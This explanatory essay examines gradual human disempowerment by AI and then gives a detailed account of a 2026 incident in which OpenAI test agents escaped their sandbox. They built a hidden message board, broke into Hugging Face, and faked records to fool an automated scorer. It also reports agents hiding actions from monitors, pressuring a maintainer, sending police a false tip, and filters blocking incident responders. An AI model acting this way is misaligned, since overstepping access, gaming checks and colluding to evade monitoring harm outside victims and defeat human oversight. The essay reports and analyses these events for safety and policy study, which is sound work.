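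Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it stayed one. Many countries that AI might enrich have strong courts, parties and newspapers, so they would start out more like Norway than the Congo. But Norway also kept taxing wages and still needed its nurses, teachers and engineers, because oil couldn't do their jobs.

Oil fields also can't be moved. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign companies had to deal with the governments that controlled the oil, whereas AI companies present AI as something any country can "grow". A government can threaten to give an oil field to another company, but it has less power over an AI firm that can move its work to data centres abroad. It may therefore find it hard to collect the $140 billion in the first place.

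The comparison with oil states is too gloomy in another way. Oil states can sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, but AI firms in a large economy need many customers at home. If people had no income, the businesses that sell to them would suffer, and so would the AI firms that serve those businesses. That gives governments and companies a selfish reason to make sure people have money to spend, though people could have that money and still have little power.

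The token-tax paper concludes from the comparison that governments should tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before losing their incentive to look after citizens. Voters can win such a law more easily while the country still depends on their work.

### Could voters and owners refuse?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, wrote the most detailed criticism of the argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but says some will still own the machines and receive the income from them, which they could ask AI to invest. If AI systems themselves earned money, governments could tax most of it and give it to people. Rich consumers would also still decide which films and songs made a profit.

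Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and thinks a future in which everyone loses power is much less likely. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would allow themselves to lose power.

He is probably right that the paper moves too quickly from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. But this is little comfort to anyone who owns no shares. If a government no longer needs a nurse's taxes, she loses about as much influence whether it listens to 200 shareholders or to an AI system. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and people who live entirely on dividends have no work to fall back on if they lose their shares.

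Voting is a stronger defence against disempowerment than ownership. Pensioners produce little that governments can tax, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them because they vote. That counts against the idea that a state serves only the people whose work it needs. However, workers have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether votes would protect people if hardly anyone's work were needed.

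Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Voters could end up in a similar position if AI systems wrote the laws and chose which options reached Parliament. Still, British monarchs noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a war against Parliament, which executed him. If people resisted losing their own power even half as hard, there would be open conflict rather than a gradual loss of control.

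In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains mainly that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Borrowing a metaphor from a historian of warfare, he argues that technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

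Jedlička has found a real gap, because the chain of events would break if Hammer Co.'s former workers occupied the factory or elected a government that banned the robots. Americans have already proposed bans on new data centres and self-driving cars. But protesters usually succeed by withholding something, such as labour, money, votes or obedience, and "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI would make several of these less valuable. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before most people feel they have lost much.

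Jedlička also doesn't think that people will simply cope. He expects major conflict and coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating powerful AI, even if it never arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they believe it is about to fail. The economist Zoë Hitzig describes a small version of this effect in Sun (2026), *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for the *New York Times*. She says that when chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, so jobs may disappear sooner than efficiency alone would justify. After the payments company Block laid off nearly half its staff, its share price jumped 25% in after-hours trading.

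### Would honest AI warn people?

Davidson's second argument is that AI systems could tell people what was happening. If developers had solved alignment, world leaders and company bosses could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether they were about to lose control, and it would tell them. He also thinks that letting AI make decisions could be good, because people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to a better decision-maker might be a serious mistake.

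In the LessWrong discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter hopes for AI that works as an extension of its user, which they compare to walking on prosthetic legs instead of being carried in a sedan chair. Such an assistant could give people more influence by helping a tenant understand a contract or a voter understand a budget.

A bank's AI system would presumably serve the bank, and a tax office's would serve the tax office. Each could follow its instructions faithfully and still make customers or taxpayers less important. People might have honest assistants of their own, but a warning from one wouldn't give them the means to act on it. For example, an assistant could truthfully tell a translator that AI was destroying her profession, and also that she would earn less next month if she refused to use it.

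People may also choose assistants that don't warn them. Davidson tried to build the best version of the argument he was criticising. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, who increasingly prefer products that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. People who want honest assistants can still buy them, but others dismiss their warnings as snobbery. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

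Two formal models published since the paper describe how a person can lose influence over decisions they still officially make. Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, both at the research organisation RAND, identify three ways AI could erode human agency: it can replace people in a decision, in effect become a member of the group that decides, or control the agenda. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. If an AI system shows a city council three sites for a new hospital, the councillors may never learn that there was a fourth.

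*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. For example, an investor might check the first ten recommendations carefully and follow the hundredth without reading it. The harm a single answer could do therefore changes with use, even if a developer tested for it before launch. An adviser can gain influence this way just by continuing to give advice, even if it is neither dishonest nor especially intelligent.

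*Who's in Charge?* (2026), published by Anthropic, provides some evidence from actual chatbots. It examines conversations in which relying on an AI system could distort how people see reality or lead them to judgements that aren't really their own. It doesn't count deference as harmful in itself, since following good medical advice can be sensible. Sun writes that Anthropic found a small but growing fraction of Claude users leaving their most personal and important decisions to Claude, and that these users often regretted it later, including one who told Claude, "You made me do stupid things."

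*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how these private choices could add up. People working with AI will compete with people working without it before AI agents compete with people directly. If the teams with AI are more efficient, they will win even when their work reflects human values less well. This is still a hypothesis, and regretting advice about a relationship is very different from a country losing control of its government.

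### Does competition punish restraint?

The argument relies heavily on competition. Hammer Co. buys the robots because a rival would, and governments worry about falling behind other governments. Davidson replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they could agree to hold back. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes an agreement easier to keep.

Suppose two companies each decide every year whether to hold back or rush. They earn 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single year this is the prisoner's dilemma that Basu describes, and each would rush. But suppose each holds back until the other rushes, then rushes every year afterwards. A company that rushes first earns 2 more that year but 2 less in every later year. Holding back therefore earns at least as much on average if there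 is at least a 50% chance each year that the contest will continue.

Agreements between companies only work if each company can see what the other is doing and expects to deal with it again. A company that thinks the first to build superintelligence will win permanently has no future dealings to consider. In gradual disempowerment, no single year decides the outcome, so agreements should be easier to keep than in the race that *AI 2027* describes.

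But the gradual version also involves many more decisions. A few dozen leaders might agree to limit the most powerful models while millions of shops, hospitals and households went on replacing people with the models they already had. Only a rule that applied to all of them would remove the disadvantage of holding back. In her follow-up, *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun cites an example from the analyst Matt Sheehan, in which labour arbitrators in Beijing ruled that firing someone because AI can do their job violates China's labour contract law. Such a rule protects considerate employers from less considerate rivals in China, but not from rivals abroad.

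Basu points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and that restraint came after its rivals had built their own. He thinks the same may be true of AI. But a government could save money every week by replacing its clerks with AI, and it has no such routine incentive to use nuclear weapons.

### How likely, and how soon?

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives neither a date by which people would lose control nor a probability that they will. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days with the paper, so his estimate is mostly useful as a sign that he thinks other dangers are more urgent.

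The argument is hard to test without a timescale. If people use more AI over a comfortable year, they could be adapting well or slowly losing influence. Measurements could help tell which is happening. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision a system makes.

Even these measurements can be misread. If a hospital's doctors rejected 12% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% a few years later, the system might have improved or the doctors might have stopped checking. The hospital could find out by mixing in recommendations it knew were wrong and counting how many the doctors caught.

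*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want research on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, where the tipping points are, and which remedies work. So the mechanism is plausible, but nobody yet knows how far it has gone or whether it leads to catastrophe.

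Davidson thinks a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have better AI to help solve it. This is reasonable for research that will be easier later. It is less reasonable for laws that depend on voters having bargaining power, because voters lose that power as they wait. Gradual disempowerment may also contribute to sudden takeover, since a misaligned system could more easily seize a government that had already let AI run its police and courts. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author wrote that this connection was a large part of their interest in the subject, but conceded that the paper had not developed it much.

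### The insiders who fear for everyone else

Sun interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts, and found that many people who build AI expect ordinary people to lose their economic power. She writes that most people she knows in the industry "think the median person is screwed". Some believe in a "permanent underclass", the theory that people have only a short time to build wealth before machines can do all human work, after which the rich will stay rich and everyone else will live on welfare.

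Several leaders of AI companies make the same argument as Kulveit and colleagues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that democracy depends on the average person having leverage through creating economic value, and that things become "kind of scary" without it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

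These insiders are an elite, but they think ordinary people will have less to bargain with, which also worries Malik and other critics of the AI companies. They don't seem to think ordinary people are too foolish or frightened to cope. Many voters are worried too. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that 72% of voters were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them, and 79% worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. Shor presented these figures at a political fund-raiser, so he had a reason to choose alarming ones, but they fit the polls that found the public more worried about jobs than experts are.

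The elite objection is stronger when it is about what insiders do. Some engineers with ethical doubts have taken jobs at AI companies to get rich before the opportunity disappears. In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper that proposed a 32-hour working week and a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. But its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a political group that spent more than $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who planned to tax AI and pay the money directly to Americans. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports Bores, but the company had not endorsed specific economic policies when Sun wrote.

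Their motives for worrying are also mixed. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies told Sun that some colleagues worry about jobs because they care about people, while others fear a revolution would be bad for business. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, said he would tell his peers that none of them would make any money "when the country blows up". Sun found her sources gloomier in private than on the record, so they are probably not exaggerating their fears to advertise AI.

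Distance from ordinary work may also distort AI researchers' forecasts. Sun observes that most jobs are much harder to automate than software development, the only job most of these researchers have ever had. An engineer who watches Claude write good code all day may underestimate how much of a plumber's or nurse's work the model can't do. Researchers may also have more time to worry about AI than ordinary workers do. Hu Anyan, a former delivery worker in Beijing, told Sun that his old colleagues were under too much pressure to earn a living to think about AI replacing them.

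City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* says that no permanent underclass is coming and that it is odd for Sun to want the government to act when, by her own account, most economists don't expect one. Sun says she has no idea how AI will change work in the very long term and is mainly concerned about the next few years. She replies to the optimists that "fine for most" does not mean "fine for all". People insure their houses without expecting a fire, so it isn't odd to prepare for something unlikely.

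Sun's own life also shows how sensible adaptation can hurt other people. When her therapist doubled the price of a session, Sun stopped going and talked more to Claude. She makes videos on a small budget and uses AI instead of paying an editor. Both choices were reasonable for a freelancer, and neither had much effect on the economy. If millions of freelancers did the same, many therapists and editors would lose income and have to look for savings of their own.

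## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and how people responded

The Hugging Face attack took place over a few days in July 2026, unlike gradual disempowerment, which would be hard to date because no single day would stand out. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, so the public record is unusually detailed.

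### Two months of warning signs

According to OpenAI, the trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get out through a shared store of software packages, one of the few things it could use. It failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

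On 26 May some agents used the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk, adds that on 11 June the company began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read the messages earlier agents had left.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and crashed it. OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The company shut it down, cancelled the passwords and resumed testing on 7 July.

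| Date | Event | Days until containment began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and a team notices | 55 |
| 27 June | An alarm goes off, but staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | OpenAI shuts down the compromised store | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents build a second message board and reach the internet again | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 4 |
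| 19 July | A second alarm goes off at OpenAI | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises its agents were probably responsible and begins containment | 0 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The staff on call had some excuse, since they would expect to see hacking in a test of hacking ability. But agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, which should have worried somebody whatever the test was for. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize in early July how much this mattered.

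### A weekend inside Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the July tests to measure the models' full abilities, and launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the second message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

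On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that someone had left exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the weekend, agents used stolen passwords and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run their own code on its servers. They downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to one group of machines. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and the company later reconstructed some 17,600 of their actions.

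The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, while others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own test results. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

### What the agents were after

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, which at first made the attack look like ordinary cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for not using the intended method. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that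 30% to 40% of its targets can't be solved by that method, so many agents had no honest way to pass.

The agents already had the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. They wrongly believed that it checked how they had reached their answers.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, mostly because they expected it to help the other agents cheat. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, though all the fakes they found were small experiments. Whenever an agent's reasoning included a purpose for the tampering, it was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

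These conclusions about motive are provisional. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but had only six days on its premises, could not question the experimental model and agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the agents' point of view.

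### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and told the police. They have since changed the alarm to call someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed their response.

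When the responders tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The blocking shows one way that restrictions on AI can hurt defenders. The switch is a good example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

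Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but it did not know whose they were and so could not have them switched off. OpenAI, which was able to switch them off, did not know they were attacking anyone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, while investigating the second alarm, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company again to have the passwords cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them.

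OpenAI then stopped the test and cut off the agents' internet access, about a day after the second alarm and 12 days after the agents reached the internet in July. It reported that the experimental models were shut down by 23 July, but later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, three weeks after the agents had reached the internet.

People were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July. Many agents, including the main organisers, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had found little that would help them fool the scorer.

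### How far people lost control

The attack did only enough harm to count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. According to a statement that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. Replacing passwords and rebuilding machines is expensive, but neither company's account suggests damage near $1.4 billion, where loss of control proper begins on that scale. The attack also falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unless a few hard weeks for two companies count as extremely costly. It does fit the literal wording of the EU Code, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents.

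A deviation is also supposed to be easy to stop, as it is when a shopping agent buys something without asking. The label fits this incident badly because the behavior came back after it was stopped. After OpenAI closed the first message board, agents made another within a day of renewed testing. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

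The attack would have been much worse if the agents had got malicious code into software that Hugging Face's users install. They did alter some of the company's private code, but the change never reached a release. It would also have been worse if they had thought the clues they wanted were in a hospital's computers. Overloading a package store disrupts engineers' work, but agents that overloaded a hospital's records system could have delayed operations, which might well have been a bounded loss of control.

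The damage would have been irreversible only if the agents could have kept going without OpenAI. They ran on its computers, with budgets it had set. If one had copied the model to machines elsewhere, locking away the original would not have ended the attack. But the copy would still have needed a lot of computing power, and somebody would have had to provide it or fail to notice it being used, so even an escaped copy would fall far short of a strict loss of control.

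### A warning come true, or a failed test?

People who fear loss of control can point to several parts of the record that match their claims. OpenAI trained the experimental model to be persistent, and its agents pursued a high score in ways that nobody intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Staff saw early signs and carried on, much as the committee does in the race ending of *AI 2027*, though far less was at stake and there was no apparent rival.

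The cooperation among agents also makes it harder to rely on AI systems to monitor one another. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to help detect deception, which may still work if the monitor comes from another developer. But these agents risked their own results to help strangers cheat, so a developer can't assume that one copy of a model will report another.

The attack gives much less support to the idea of a system that plots against humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not see them try to hide their reasoning. They discussed their cheating in text that people could read, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expected misalignment to be much easier to notice under that condition. This text made the agents easy to investigate afterwards, but it did not help at the time because nobody was reading it. OpenAI now plans to monitor its agents' reasoning as they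 work.

Jerry Kaplan, a sceptic who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, teaches at Stanford. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, resent being exploited and wipe out humanity. He takes agents more seriously than chatbots, though, and thinks people should worry about cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product does harm. Someone who shares his view can reasonably describe the attack as a badly run test that people detected, contained and repaired. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

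The sceptics are right about the outcome, but "contained" gives the people involved too much credit, because OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until a week after the attack had ended. Kaplan's argument also doesn't address the more careful warnings. Marks and others at Anthropic fear systems that pursue the wrong goal very capably, which they could do without coming alive or resenting anybody, as the agents in July did. Those agents support the warnings by showing that a harmful goal can be as petty as a test score. They are also evidence against the more extreme warnings, because they show that agents with petty goals may stop when their budgets run out.

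### Pauses, new incidents and inquiries

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

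Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environment. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engineers then fixed the weaknesses the agents had used. OpenAI says it found no way out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited, because much of what the July agents did was not trivial.

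The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI has learned something from these incidents. In June, staff let a single test continue after an alarm, but in September the company stopped training its best models. Still, the September escape came two months after OpenAI had begun its repairs, so the first repairs were not enough. Other companies have had trouble too. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into several government sites, and that one sent the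 Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

Politicians and regulators began to ask questions in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on", Axios reported. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, and eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Those laws mainly protect a company's customers, so they are an awkward way to deal with harm to an outsider like Hugging Face.

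Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction under the same law. But Robert Morris released his program deliberately, whereas prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Schneier also says that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right, which suggests that the political response to an AI accident may depend more on whose AI it was than on what it did.

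### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort these responses. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on who can build or have dangerous AI to become harder to enforce, so they ask what society can do once a system has spread. They describe avoidance, which makes a harmful use of AI less likely; defence, which stops a harmful use from doing its initial damage; and remedy, which limits further damage once some has occurred.

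With phishing, for example, the threat of prison may deter the fraudster (avoidance), a spam filter may catch the email (defence), and a bank may freeze the payment before the money leaves the country (remedy). Each later stage can make up for failures in the one before, so a society doesn't have to succeed at all three.

| | What helped in July | What failed | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Shutting the first message board, briefly | Impossible tasks, shared passwords and a decision to carry on after an alarm | OpenAI |
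| Defence | Barriers that kept public models and software releases untouched | Flaws in two companies' software, and passwords left online | OpenAI, its software supplier, Hugging Face and some of its users |
| Remedy | Detection, rebuilt machines, new passwords and a public warning | Blocked AI tools, and four days in which neither company knew whose agents they were | Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside experts and, later, governments |

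Avoidance failed and defence partly failed, so the response relied mostly on remedy. This is roughly how defenders of adaptation say societies cope with new technology, but their framework fits the attack imperfectly. The criminal in the phishing example chooses to do harm, whereas the people at OpenAI were running a safety test. Laws and social pressure can't deter an agent that has no information about them or doesn't respond to them, so avoidance here meant changing what one company did in its own laboratory. In practice, that is very close to the control of developers that Bernardi and colleagues wanted to supplement.

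### Planning for the next one

Two months before the attack, Gruetzemacher (2026) complained in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that researchers had written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it. His plan is for catastrophes, and its harshest measures include shutting down power grids. Its mildest level of response, which includes isolating particular systems and using automatic kill switches, would have suited the events of July well.

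He distinguishes accidental loss of control, which can arise when many agents interact in ways nobody foresaw, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system tries to undermine people's control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. They act automatically and are easy to reset, and he thinks they work because the trouble stops once the connection is broken. An adversary adapts to each measure, so people need a series of increasingly strong responses.

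The Hugging Face attack was only partly like an accident. Nobody designed the message board, and the agents weren't trying to take power from people. But after OpenAI broke the connection on 5 July, agents in the next tests found another one. A company that had planned only for accidents would have thought that breaking the first connection had ended the problem.

The test had no proper automatic cutoff either. The alarm on 27 June went to people, who considered it and let the test continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so it already had something like the right safeguard but hadn't used it in the laboratory.

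Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a threat from eliminating it, and warns that a contained system may return from dormant copies hidden on ordinary devices as soon as people relax. The keys that agents left in the package store were a much smaller version of the same problem, and the agents that used them on 19 July had not taken part in the original break-in.

He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can withstand it, so he wants reserves of food and medicine and spare power supplies. This is sensible for a national emergency. In June, however, a shutdown would have done little more than delay a test at OpenAI, and the staff still didn't order one because they didn't understand what they were looking at. Stockpiles would not have helped them understand it.

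### Ordinary people and a few firms

Only OpenAI could have prevented the attack or switched the agents off. Hugging Face's users played a smaller part. Some had exposed the passwords that let the agents in, and Hugging Face afterwards advised everyone to replace theirs. People do slowly learn to be careful with passwords, and such care would have made the agents' work harder, but nobody would have learned from it that the agents were loose.

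Some organizations were also better able to respond than others. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement pointed out that the company has spare computing power to use when it is hacked, and asked what smaller victims are supposed to do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs well enough on four small machines and need not be very expensive. That is encouraging for a small business with a good engineer, but not much help to a dental practice without one.

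Some responses do depend on one person's judgement. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressured an open-source maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes go into code that anybody can use. The agent wanted the maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Maintainers judge contributions from strangers all the time, and that habit also worked against an AI agent. This is only one refusal, and an agent can approach many maintainers, but it is the best example in these cases of the good sense that critics of the warnings have in mind.

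The maintainer could refuse because the code was available to inspect. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government was not told for months. Until then, officials had no reason to check the records or warn patients. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Those organisations can now look for damage and change their passwords, but how soon they could start depended on what OpenAI had found in its own records and when it chose to tell them.
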